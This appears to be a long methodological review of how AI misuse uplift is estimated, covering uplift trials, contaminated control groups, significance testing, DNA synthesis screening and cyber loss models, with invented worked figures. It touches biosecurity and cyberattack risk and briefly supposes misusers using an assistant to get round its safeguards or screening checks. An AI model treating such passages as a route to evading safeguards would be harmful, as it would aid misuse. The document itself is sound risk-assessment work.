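- OpenAI (2024) gave 50 experts and 50 students either the web or the web and GPT-4. It found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.
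- Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70, with eight to ten people in each condition.
- Arora and colleagues (2026) found that models multiplied the accuracy of 57 novices by 4.16 on computer-based biology tasks.

The ratios can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different tasks and different control groups, and the same gain in points gives a smaller ratio when the control group scores higher. Still, the two largest ratios come from tasks done on paper or a computer, and the laboratory trials found much less uplift. This fits the view of Hong and colleagues that good answers don't automatically give novices practical skill.

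### When the control group uses AI anyway

A control group is "contaminated" when its members use the kind of tool that the trial is meant to deny them. This is a risk in trials of AI assistance because anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. One contrasted them with drug trials, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug.

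AI can reach the control group in several ways. A search engine may put an AI-written summary above its results, and the pages it lists may also be AI-written. Participants may ask a commercial assistant for help at home, or get tips from someone in the other group.

The usual effect is to make uplift over a no-AI baseline look too small. Let $p_0$ be the success rate without any AI, $p_1$ the rate with the tested model, and $p_c$ the rate among controls who use some other AI. If a share $c$ of controls do so, and they are otherwise like the rest, the measured difference is

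$$(p_1 - p_0) - c\,(p_c - p_0)$$

Suppose 10% of participants succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, but a quarter of the control group uses an AI that helps as much as the tested model. The control group's success rate rises to 15%, so the measured gain is 15 percentage points instead of 20, and the ratio of success rates is 2 instead of 3. A developer that relied on these results would underestimate the risk.

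The bias can go in the opposite direction if the AI that control participants use is less helpful than having no AI. A confident but mistaken summary at the top of a search page could lower $p_c$ below $p_0$, which would make the tested model look more helpful than it is. Control participants could also outperform the treatment group if they secretly used a better model than the one being tested.

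AI-written pages are harder to classify because both groups can open them. Good pages give the control group some of the help that AI provides. Searching takes longer when there are many poor pages, but people with the model can ask it instead, so the measured uplift would be higher than it would have been without the poor pages.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to prevent contamination of the control group. They blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search results, on the participants' devices and on the network. The groups worked in separate spaces, and participants agreed not to study the tasks at home. In exit surveys, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had benefited as much as the group given AI, the trial would have shown about 95% of the true difference. Unreported use could have a larger effect, since the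 surveys relied on participants' honesty.

Researchers disagree about what to do with participants who break the rules. Some of those whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed support removing them, perhaps after letting participants confess without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines* favours keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group for the main analysis. This is safer because people who cheat may be more determined or more stuck than the others, and removing them from one group would undo some of the balance from randomisation.

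The guidelines suggest a second analysis that corrects for actual use by dividing the difference in success rates between the groups by the difference in the share of people who used AI. In the example, everyone in the treatment group and a quarter of the controls used it, so dividing 15 points by 0.75 gives the true 20 points. This works only if the AI that controls used was as helpful as the tested model. Hong and colleagues took a simpler approach, repeating their analysis without the four controls, and their conclusions didn't change.

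AI use by the control group contaminates a trial only if the trial is meant to have a no-AI baseline. If the baseline is current AI, it would be a mistake to bar the control group from using AI.

### Returning to the web of 2023

A trial with a no-AI baseline of 2023-level technology could limit the control group to online resources available that year. This would remove AI summaries and most AI-written pages, but also every ordinary textbook, video and research paper published since.

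If the control group alone had the older resources, the model's estimated uplift would include the effect of several years of new public information. In the worked example, using a baseline with 2021 tools similarly included the effect of better tools in the assistant's estimated uplift.

Giving both groups the older web would solve only part of the problem. A newer model has learned from material published after 2023, so it would provide public information that the control group couldn't look up. Someone misusing AI today would also have both the model and the current web, a combination the trial would exclude.

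The participants may also have changed since 2023. They may have learned some of the subject from a chatbot, or grown so used to one that they search less well than they would have then. They also know which group they are in. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, controls became more convinced over the eight weeks that language models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced. Controls who feel disadvantaged may try less hard, which would exaggerate uplift. Both groups in this trial reported similar effort and frustration, so any such effect was probably small.

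Hong and colleagues avoided the worst of these difficulties by using the web as it was in 2025 and blocking AI tools. Their control group could read recent papers and watch recent videos. But few people now search the web without AI, so the comparison is still artificial. The study also measures uplift only over a no-AI baseline.

A trial could also measure uplift over current AI by using three groups, one with no AI, one with the AI already available, and one with the new model. Suppose their success rates are 10%, 25% and 30% (invented figures). The new model then adds 20 percentage points over no AI and 5 over current AI. The smaller gain is much harder to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting the gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a standard approximation gives about 64 people per group for the 20-point gain and about 1,360 per group for the 5-point gain.

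### Comparing a model with a search engine directly

Evaluators can avoid recruiting participants by comparing a model's answers with what a search engine finds. In a study of fraud, for example, graders could check whether a model's answer contains anything useful that isn't in the search results. This addresses Vaccaro and colleagues' complaint that red teams often leave out the comparison with search. It is also easy to repeat, whereas testing another model in a trial means recruiting new people, as one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out.

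The result depends on how well the evaluator searches. An evaluator who reads only the first page of results will set a weak baseline and may overstate what the model adds. An expert who knows the right technical terms will set a strong baseline and may conclude that the model adds nothing, even if a novice would never have found the same information. As in a trial, the evaluator also has to decide whether the search engine's own AI summary belongs in the baseline.

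Such a comparison also leaves out the person who would have to use the answer. A model may save someone weeks by gathering public facts from fifty pages, or it may give an excellent answer that a novice can't apply. These evaluations are therefore better at showing that an answer is unremarkable than at measuring how much a model changes anyone's chance of success.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), developers who test without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and give and explain another point of comparison. Developers who do use one should describe who the people were, how they performed and how the test drew out their best performance.

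Even a test with a well-described human baseline may not measure uplift, because many tests compare a model working alone with people working alone. A model that beats experts on such a test could still be of little use to a novice, so measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

### Describing the comparison

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers specify and justify what the control group uses, whether that is no tool, an alternative tool, standard practice or a dummy version of the interface. Everything except the AI should be the same in both groups. It also recommends a standard sentence for reporting the result. For Hong and colleagues' main finding, this would read roughly: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, assignment to mid-2025 language models multiplied completion by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to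 2.62), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks.

That sentence prevents several common misreadings, but it doesn't mention that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. For misuse estimates, adding a list of the external factors that the organisers supplied or removed would show readers which steps of a real attempt the trial did not test.

Keeping conditions identical can make a trial less realistic. Giving the control group a dummy interface would stop a badly designed screen from distorting the result, but a real person without AI would use an ordinary browser. People with a model also work differently. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, they ran fewer searches than the controls, although both groups had the same search access. Requiring them to search as often as the controls would have removed part of the model's effect.

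Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison within one study, from the baseline, a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Some of their interviewees want standard sets of tools for both, so that results from different trials are easier to compare. They also want the choice of tools to suit the decision being made. These aims conflict when a standard set excludes AI that most people already use. In either case, publishing the exact tools lets readers judge whether the set suits their own question.

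Reports often give too little detail about how a study was run. One interviewee said it can be hard to tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week. The literature can also be inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues write that the 2024 evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic had no control groups or randomisation, but in their table they describe one as a randomised trial and the other as a controlled trial with three arms.

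STREAM is only a partial remedy, since its main checklist covers tests of models on fixed sets of questions. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on trials with human participants, so *Principles and Guidelines* slightly overstates the gap when it says that STREAM excludes randomised trials altogether. STREAM also assesses how clearly developers report a test, not how good the test was, so a developer could meet the standard with a clear account of a badly chosen baseline.

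### Whether hypothesis tests suit these studies

Most of these trials test whether a result is statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the model had no effect. Gupta and colleagues use the common 5% level but tighten it because they test many measures. Without that correction, 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. The correction requires stronger evidence on each measure, which makes real uplift on any one of them easier to miss.

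*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. It also recommends reporting the effect size with a confidence interval instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also want studies to estimate effects rather than rely only on tests of whether AI helps.

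The stricter significance level makes sense for a company that wants to advertise that its model improves people's work. For misuse, missing uplift that exists is the more dangerous mistake, and a stricter level makes it more likely unless the trial has more participants. Moving from 5% to 0.5% in a one-sided test takes about 74% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. The trial that Hong and colleagues planned would need about 260 people instead of 150.

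A non-significant result is also easy to misread as evidence of safety. A trial with ten participants would probably show no significant effect even if the model doubled their chance of success. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by running a small trial.

A better test for a release decision would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would state the largest uplift it could accept and release the model only if the whole confidence interval lay below that figure. *Principles and Guidelines* mentions a version of this, called equivalence testing, for studies in which researchers expect little or no effect. Under this test, a small trial would count against release, because its interval would be wide. On their main measure, Hong and colleagues' data would support a claim that the models less than tripled novices' success under the trial's conditions, but not a claim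 that the models less than doubled it.

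## Tools, defences and legal controls

High equipment costs, policing and victims' defences are barriers to misuse. Analysts represent a barrier in an estimate as a lower chance of success, a longer attempt, fewer attempts or less damage. Giving a barrier the same setting in the scenarios with and without the AI assistant, as the constancy assumption requires, can still produce the wrong uplift, because the barrier may hold back people without the assistant more.

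### Four ways into the estimate

The table adds one barrier at a time to the worked example, with the same setting in both scenarios.

| Barrier (invented figures) | What it changes | Risk, no assistant | Risk, assistant with safeguards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | | 14 | 37 | 23 |
| Suppliers check their buyers | Halves every chance of success | 7 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| A waiting period for a purchase | Takes one month from every attempt | 10.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 |
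| Better policing deters some people | Cuts attempts from 10 a year to 8 | 11.2 | 29.6 | 18.4 |
| Victims keep backups | Cuts damage per success from 1,000 units to 700 | 9.8 | 25.9 | 16.1 |

The waiting period takes up one month of each attempt, so the chance of success is that of an attempt a month shorter, estimated by interpolation. Someone with twelve months has eleven left to work in, and their chance of success without the assistant falls from 1.0% to 0.9%.

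This assumes that misusers can do nothing useful while they wait. If people with the assistant could spend the month getting past its safeguards, while people without it lost the month, the risk with the assistant could stay as high as 37 units. The uplift would then rise to 26.5, even though the law imposed the same wait on everyone.

One barrier can also fit several rows. A law on a restricted material may deter some people, delay others and stop the rest, so an analyst who counted its full effect in each row would exaggerate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has rules to prevent this double counting. Some of its models treat a failure to assemble the necessary resources as fewer attempts, not as a lower chance of success, because the attacker never launches an attack. Some also leave out "defence evasion" as a separate step because the success rates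 of other steps already reflect it.

### When a control binds unequally

Suppose an attempt has two steps, preparing a plan and buying a restricted item (all figures are invented). Without the assistant, 10% of misusers complete the preparation and 20% of those obtain the item, so 2% succeed. With the assistant, 30% complete the preparation, so 6% succeed. A stricter check on buyers then cuts the chance of obtaining the item from 20% to 10%.

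If the assistant helps only with the preparation, the stricter check halves the success rate, to 1% without the assistant and 3% with it. But if the assistant also helps people satisfy the check, 16% of its users might still obtain the item, and 4.8% would succeed. The check would then cut their success rate by only a fifth.

Applying those proportions to the worked example reduces the risk from 14 units to 7 without the assistant, and from 37 to 29.6 with it:

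| Conditions (invented figures) | Risk, no assistant | Risk, assistant with safeguards | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 14 | 37 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Control that halves both risks | 7 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Control that the assistant weakens | 7 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 4.2 |

The weakened control prevents 7.4 units of harm a year with the assistant available, even though the two uplift figures, 22.6 and 23, are nearly the same. A government that relied on uplift alone might abolish a useful law.

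The analyst would also miss that the assistant has made the legal control less effective. If the control still halved the risk, 18.5 units would remain instead of 29.6, so the assistant has undone 11.1 units of protection. The rise in the ratio from 2.6 to 4.2 reflects this, but someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that the control had made matters worse.

The weakened control and the better policing in the first table leave the same risk once the assistant is deployed, 29.6 units. Yet the uplift is 22.6 with the control and 18.4 with the policing, because the control reduces risk more when there is no assistant. Choosing between them by uplift would favour the policing, even though it leaves no less risk after deployment.

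More generally, if a control removes a fraction $c_0$ of the risk without the assistant and $c_1$ of the risk with it, the new uplift is

$$U' = U - \left(c_1R_{post} - c_0R_{none}\right)$$

A control reduces uplift only if it removes more units of harm with the assistant than without it. In the example, a control that halves the risk without the assistant has to cut the risk with it by more than about 19% to reduce uplift. If it cut that risk by only 10%, the risk would be 7 units without the assistant and 33.3 units with it. Uplift would rise to 26.3 units, although the control lowered the risk in both scenarios.

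The mistake can also affect a release decision. Under the earlier 15-unit limit, the assistant passes if the control halves both risks but fails if the assistant weakens the control.

Current evidence in biology suggests that models help mostly with steps before the physical barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while hands-on skill and laboratory work remain substantial obstacles. If so, a control on laboratory equipment should reduce the risk with AI and the risk without it by a similar proportion. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this for long, because laboratory automation and biological design software could turn some physical obstacles into problems that AI can help solve.

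A control also affects some groups more than others. Chan and colleagues say that lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help, so their own practical skills still limit them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders bypass verification and monitoring. A stricter check on outside buyers would therefore do little to stop an insider. An average over all misusers hides these differences, and the average becomes outdated if the assistant changes which misusers are likely to succeed.

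### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a company as text and receive the physical molecule. Many companies screen these orders for sequences linked to pathogens or toxins, and investigate the customer if they find one. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point between designing something on a computer and making it. Screening is an external control in estimates of biological misuse uplift, whether it is voluntary or required by law. The rules for screening were changing in late 2026.

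Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice in the US. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that many providers follow an industry consortium's protocol, which is based on federal guidance. He says a company that skips screening can win orders that others delay or refuse. Gammack's company makes synthetic DNA and would benefit from rules that bound its competitors, but his point about incentives is still plausible.

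Federal rules now go further for some customers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a new executive-branch policy that covers federally funded science. Extending it to everyone else would take an act of Congress. One such proposal, a Senate bill introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make providers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Gammack adds that a California bill would set similar requirements within the state.

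Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the technical standard for DNA screening from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, would also change, on 13 October. Providers would then have to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble an entry on a government list. The government had promised guidance before that date on how to apply the new standard, but had not yet issued it.

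The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory in the EU. Either position may have changed by late 2026, so an estimate for the UK or the EU requires checking the current law there. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell in the US.

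In an estimate, "DNA screening held constant" could mean any of these arrangements. Suppose the control in the worked example is screening by resemblance. It halves the risk without the assistant but cuts the risk with the assistant by only a fifth, because AI helps some people design sequences that look unlike the listed ones. The uplift is 22.6 units. If screening by function replaced it and halved both risks, the uplift would be 11.5 units. The earlier estimate would then be about twice the new figure, and the assistant would meet a 15-unit limit that it had previously exceeded.

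Analysts seem at least as likely to make the opposite error and assume that a new control will work when it won't. An analyst who assumed in September that the new standard would work from 13 October would have estimated 11.5 units. If providers couldn't apply it without the missing guidance, the true figure would have stayed near 22.6. It is also unclear how much a general-purpose assistant weakens screening by resemblance. A novice may never try to design a new sequence, in which case either standard could affect both scenarios about equally.

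The policy covers only federally funded science, so an analyst who treated it as a national requirement would credit it with stopping customers it doesn't cover. It could still affect some of those customers indirectly, if providers that want federally funded business decide to screen every order.

A policy target is also not a safe measure of current practice. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The first figure is a share of companies, which may differ greatly in how many orders they fill.

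Even screening 80% of orders wouldn't necessarily give 80% of the protection. If misusers in the example chose a provider at random, the risks would be 8.4 units without the assistant and about 31.1 with it. If they could always find a provider that didn't screen, the risks would return to 14 and 37. Uplift would be 22.7 units in the first case and 23 in the second, so it would be almost the same whether or not the control worked. Joshua and colleagues' goals for screening include creating enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers are lax.

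Screening also covers only one way of obtaining material. Anterola and colleagues argue that analysts should treat the routes to acquisition as substitutes for one another. If two independent routes each had a 10% chance of success, someone who could try both would have a 19% chance. Halving the chance on the screened route would reduce this to 14.5%, a cut of less than a quarter. An analyst who assumed that the screened route was the only one would predict a cut of half.

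### How the cyber risk models set their baseline

Cyberattacks are common enough that analysts can use data on past attacks as well as expert judgement. The December 2025 study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses both for its nine attack scenarios, which range from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. Its no-AI baseline can include AI too weak to solve the easiest of the study's benchmark tasks.

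The historical figures come from security companies, consultancies, law enforcement, government agencies and the specialist press. Most cover roughly the previous two or three years, which the study's researchers treat as a period before attackers widely adopted AI. The researchers used the figures to set a baseline value for each input, such as the number of attempts per attacker. One cybersecurity expert then reviewed each baseline, and the researchers usually accepted any suggested changes.

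The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes a test of this review. The researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that he was not just approving what he saw, but only weak evidence that the other figures were right. He may have caught only obvious errors, and an outdated figure that was accurate two years earlier would be harder to spot. The researchers also worry that showing experts a finished baseline draws their estimates towards it.

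In the second stage, experts estimate how those inputs change when attackers have AI. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they considered ransomware attacks against small businesses. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI capability. For each probability, experts are asked to consider which defences the AI helps attackers overcome and which would hold regardless. Their estimates can therefore differ in how much AI affects each step. For example, an expert who thinks AI defeats email filters but not offline backups can raise the probability of the first step without changing that of the later one.

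The researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different specialists. On the one scenario that human and simulated experts both assessed, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

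The study reports the results as three kinds of uplift:

- Efficacy uplift is the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the baseline chance. With the AI of late 2025, it rose in all the scenarios except data breaches and espionage.
- Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the baseline number. It was largest for phishing and data breaches.
- Target uplift means that attackers can move on to larger or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers compared attacks on small and large targets.

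The evidence for target uplift was mixed. In the models, AI increased the number of ransomware groups attacking small businesses but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. For critical infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large facilities than at small ones, but successful attacks rose less. Target uplift matters for the constancy assumption because attackers can face different defences even if no organisation changes its own. The average success rate could then fall because attackers had moved to harder targets.

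In the models for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, expected harm was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts sometimes reasoned that AI tools would slow or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the drop came from how the study handled uncertainty. The baselines had wide, skewed ranges, and the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones.

The study calculates the average of an uncertain quantity by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. In an invented example, if the most likely damage is 1 unit and the range is 0 to 20, the average is 4. If the range narrows to 0.5 to 1.5, the average is 1. Expected damage falls by three-quarters even though the most likely damage has not changed. To isolate the effect of AI, analysts therefore have to hold external factors constant and treat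 uncertainty the same way in both scenarios.

### How far the loss estimates move

In a July 2026 paper on harmonising developers' thresholds, Anterola and colleagues calculate the annual harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. They use a central baseline of 500 billion dollars of cybercrime damage a year and repeat the calculation at both ends of its 90% confidence interval.

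| Who can use the model | Added harm, baseline of $100 billion | Added harm, baseline of $500 billion | Added harm, baseline of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
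| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The estimates vary tenfold because the model adds a fixed percentage to the baseline, about 13.6% with public access. Anterola and colleagues compare the results with a reference level of 1 billion dollars a year, loosely based on a figure for single incidents in Californian law. At every baseline in the table, the estimate for public access is above that level and the estimate for vetted access is below it. The baseline would have to fall to about 7.4 billion dollars, less than half the losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, before the estimate for public access fell to the reference level.

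The estimate also depends more on the baseline than on the model's measured ability. If the model had completed two of the ten simulated attacks instead of six, the central estimate would be 55.9 billion dollars. If it had completed none, and the attacks that this test informs contributed nothing, the estimate would be 49.9 billion. The difference between the best and worst test results is 18 billion dollars, compared with 122 billion between the highest and lowest baselines.

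The range in the table leaves out some important uncertainty because it changes only the size of the baseline, so each type of attack keeps the same share of the total. Anterola and colleagues chose those shares to add up to 500 billion dollars. They acknowledge that the large contribution from unsophisticated attacks results from that choice and is not an independent finding. A new defence that stopped most phishing but not ransomware would change the shares, and scaling the total can't represent that.

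The calculation also counts only the additional attacks that AI makes possible and assumes that existing attackers do no better than before. If existing attackers in the three lowest of the paper's five skill tiers reached the success rates it assigns to the additional attacks, the added harm would be about $96.5 billion higher, more than doubling the central estimate without any change to the baseline.

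### Whether past attacks can stand for present ones

Records of past attacks reflect past defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that data more than a year old may not describe the current situation, but often has to use them because little else is available. Attackers also change their methods. One ransomware group used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but increasingly only steals them. Good backups protect against encryption but not theft, so they may now prevent less harm.

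Outdated figures can make an uplift estimate too low or too high, depending on which scenarios they are used in. Suppose defences have halved every chance of success in the worked example since researchers collected the data. The true risks are now 14 units without the assistant and 37 with it, so the true uplift is 23. Under the old defences, the risks would have been 28 and 74. An analyst who subtracts the old baseline from a current estimate with the assistant gets an uplift of 9 units, and one who assumes the old defences in both scenarios gets 46.

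Both cyber studies adjust baseline figures for AI, so if those figures reflect outdated defences, the studies are more likely to overestimate the added harm, as in the second case. Their ratios would be more reliable, but only if the newer defences work equally well against attackers with and without AI.

More recent data would reflect current defences, but they would also include attacks that used AI. Anterola and colleagues, for example, use a central figure of 500 billion dollars as their baseline without AI. That figure comes from an early 2026 estimate of cybercrime, and attackers were already getting meaningful help from AI in 2025, so the baseline probably includes some of the harm they want to measure. For cyberattacks, there may be no period that combines today's defences with attackers who don't use AI.

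The same figure combines losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. If companies spent another 20 billion dollars on security and lost 20 billion less to attacks, the total would stay the same. Someone using it as a baseline would miss the improvement in defences and assume that the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause had not changed.

Missing records cause further errors. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Better detection could make attacks seem more common while making them less successful. The December study sensibly widens its ranges to allow for poor data, but a wider range around an outdated figure may not include the current one.

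Simulated attacks avoid some of these problems because researchers can run them against up-to-date systems, but they don't reproduce real conditions either. For one type of attack on companies, Anterola and colleagues take a 60% chance of success from the simulated network. They get only 8.4% when they multiply the chances of the individual steps, most of which come from the December study's ransomware scenario. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated added harm from the two attack types that rely on this success rate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

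Past data therefore seem good enough for a rough estimate of the size of the cyber problem, and the conclusion about public access holds even if that estimate is far off. The data are much less reliable for estimating the chance of getting past a particular defence, which an analyst needs to know to tell whether AI weakens that defence.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so nobody can check estimates of attempts, success or casualties against outcomes. Experts can still judge how strong a barrier such as DNA screening is, but there are too few past attacks to show whether they are right.

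## When deployment changes the surrounding conditions

In the examples so far, legal controls and defences were the same whether or not the assistant was available. Sometimes the release itself changes them. If a government tightens its rules because a developer released the assistant, the new rules exist only in the action scenario, so the assumption that external factors are the same in both scenarios is false.

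Suppose the government introduces the control that halves every chance of success, and does so only because of the release (all figures are still invented). Without the release, there would be no control and the risk would be 14 units a year. With both the assistant and the control, the risk is 18.5 units instead of 37, so the release raises the risk by 4.5 units a year.

Those 4.5 units are the total uplift, which allows external factors to respond to deployment. The 23 units calculated earlier are the fixed-factor uplift, which sets external factors to the same values in both scenarios. If $R(1,z)$ and $R(0,z)$ are the risks with and without the assistant when external factors have the setting $z$, then

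$$U_{fixed}(z) = R(1,z) - R(0,z)$$

$$U_{total} = R(1,z_1) - R(0,z_0)$$

where $z_1$ is the setting that follows a release and $z_0$ is the setting without one. The two are equal if the release changes nothing outside the model.

### Direct and total effects

Statisticians who study cause and effect use the same distinction. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill may cause some clots directly and prevent others by preventing pregnancies. The total effect combines the two and varies with how many women would otherwise become pregnant. The direct effect, with pregnancy held fixed, is a more stable biological relationship that researchers can apply to other populations. Fixed-factor uplift has a similar advantage, because analysts can estimate it without predicting how a particular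 government will react.

Pearl separates two ways of holding a factor fixed. For a "controlled" direct effect, the analyst chooses one level and applies it to everyone. For a "natural" direct effect, the factor stays at whatever level it would have had without the cause. In the example, the control would not have existed without the assistant, so the natural direct effect is 23 units. The controlled direct effect is also 23 units if the analyst chooses "no control", but 11.5 with "control in force".

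### Why the split is not unique

There are two ways to divide the total uplift into a part due to the assistant and a part due to the control, and they give different results.

| Risk per year (invented figures) | No control | Control in force |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 14 units | 7 units |
| Assistant with safeguards | 37 units | 18.5 units |

The total uplift is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells of the table. If the analyst adds the assistant first, the risk rises by 23 units and the control then removes 18.5. If the analyst adds the control first, it removes 7 units and the assistant then adds 11.5. Both orders give a total of 4.5 units, and neither is more correct. Pearl proves that the total effect always splits in these two ways. The splits differ here because the control removes more risk when the assistant is available.

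An analyst who measured each change separately against a world with neither the assistant nor the control would get plus 23 and minus 7, which add up to 16 instead of the total effect of 4.5. Separate changes add up to the total effect only when the two causes don't interact. The terminology is also easy to misread. In the terms of *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the 23 units are the "pure" natural direct effect and the 11.5 units are the "total" natural direct effect, which is different from the total effect.

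Subtracting a fixed-factor uplift from the total doesn't always leave a meaningful remainder either. Suppose an analyst fixed the control at half strength, so that it removed a quarter of the risk in both scenarios. The fixed-factor uplift would be 17.25 units and the remainder minus 12.75. That remainder doesn't match the amount of risk the control removes with the assistant (18.5) or without it (7). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes such a remainder as perhaps an interesting mathematical object, but uses the term "indirect effect" only for changes that follow from the cause.

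In an extreme case, the direct and indirect effects are both zero but the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins would have any effect alone. The equivalent for misuse would be an assistant that is harmless until other companies build tools around it, and tools that are useless without the assistant. A fixed-factor estimate made before release would be zero, however much harm the combination later caused.

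Fixed-factor uplift, which is measured at the conditions before release, is too high if the responses to a release reduce risk on balance and too low if they add to it, so it isn't automatically the cautious estimate. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* makes a parallel point about vaccines. The infections a programme averts directly are a lower bound on all those it averts, provided that its indirect effect isn't harmful.

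### Which figure suits which decision

Pearl's example of a drug that causes headaches illustrates which figure to use for which decision. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Judging whether the drug benefits the population, given how people actually take aspirin, requires the total effect, while deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment requires the drug's effect both with and without aspirin.

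A forecaster is in the first position and needs total uplift, weighted by how likely each response is. If there is a 60% chance that the release prompts the control, the expected risk after release is 0.6 × 18.5 + 0.4 × 37 = 25.9 units, and the expected total uplift is 11.9.

A regulator needs all four figures in the table. Once the assistant is available, introducing the control reduces the risk by 18.5 units a year, which the regulator can weigh against the control's cost. Before release, the regulator can also consider introducing the control whether or not the assistant is released. That would reduce the risk to 7 units, and the assistant would then add 11.5.

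A developer can control its model and its safeguards but not the law, so its main figure should be the fixed-factor uplift under the conditions at release, which is 23 units. People face that added risk until somebody responds. The assistant's total uplift would be within the earlier limit of 15 units a year only if the control took effect just under seven months after release or sooner, and that assumes success rates halve immediately.

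### How a release can change conditions

The table applies several possible responses to the worked example. In every row, the risk without the assistant is 14 units and the fixed-factor uplift under the original conditions is 23.

| Response to the release (invented figures) | Risk after release | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 23 |
| A control halves every chance of success | 18.5 | 4.5 |
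| Attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year | 55.5 | 41.5 |
| Both the control and the extra attempts | 27.75 | 13.75 |
| Defenders use the assistant to cut damage by 70% | 11.1 | −2.9 |
| A rival publishes the open-weight model described earlier | 50 | 36 |

**More people attempt the harm.** With 15 attempts a year and no new control, the total uplift is 41.5 units, nearly twice the fixed-factor figure. This assumes the newcomers are as persistent as everyone else. If an assistant tempted only people who gave up after a month, the five extra attempts would add nothing, because one-month attempts never succeed against the safeguards. If the newcomers all lasted three months, they would add 20 units.

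*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. But that number would also double if the same attackers made the same number of attacks and used AI in twice as many of them. IBM's figures come closer to counting newcomers. TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever* reports that IBM found almost 50% more active ransomware groups and that IBM says AI lowers the barrier to entry. Publicly disclosed attacks rose by only 12%, however. If both figures cover the same activity, each group made about a quarter fewer disclosed attacks on average, so the number of attackers is a poor measure of the number of attempts.

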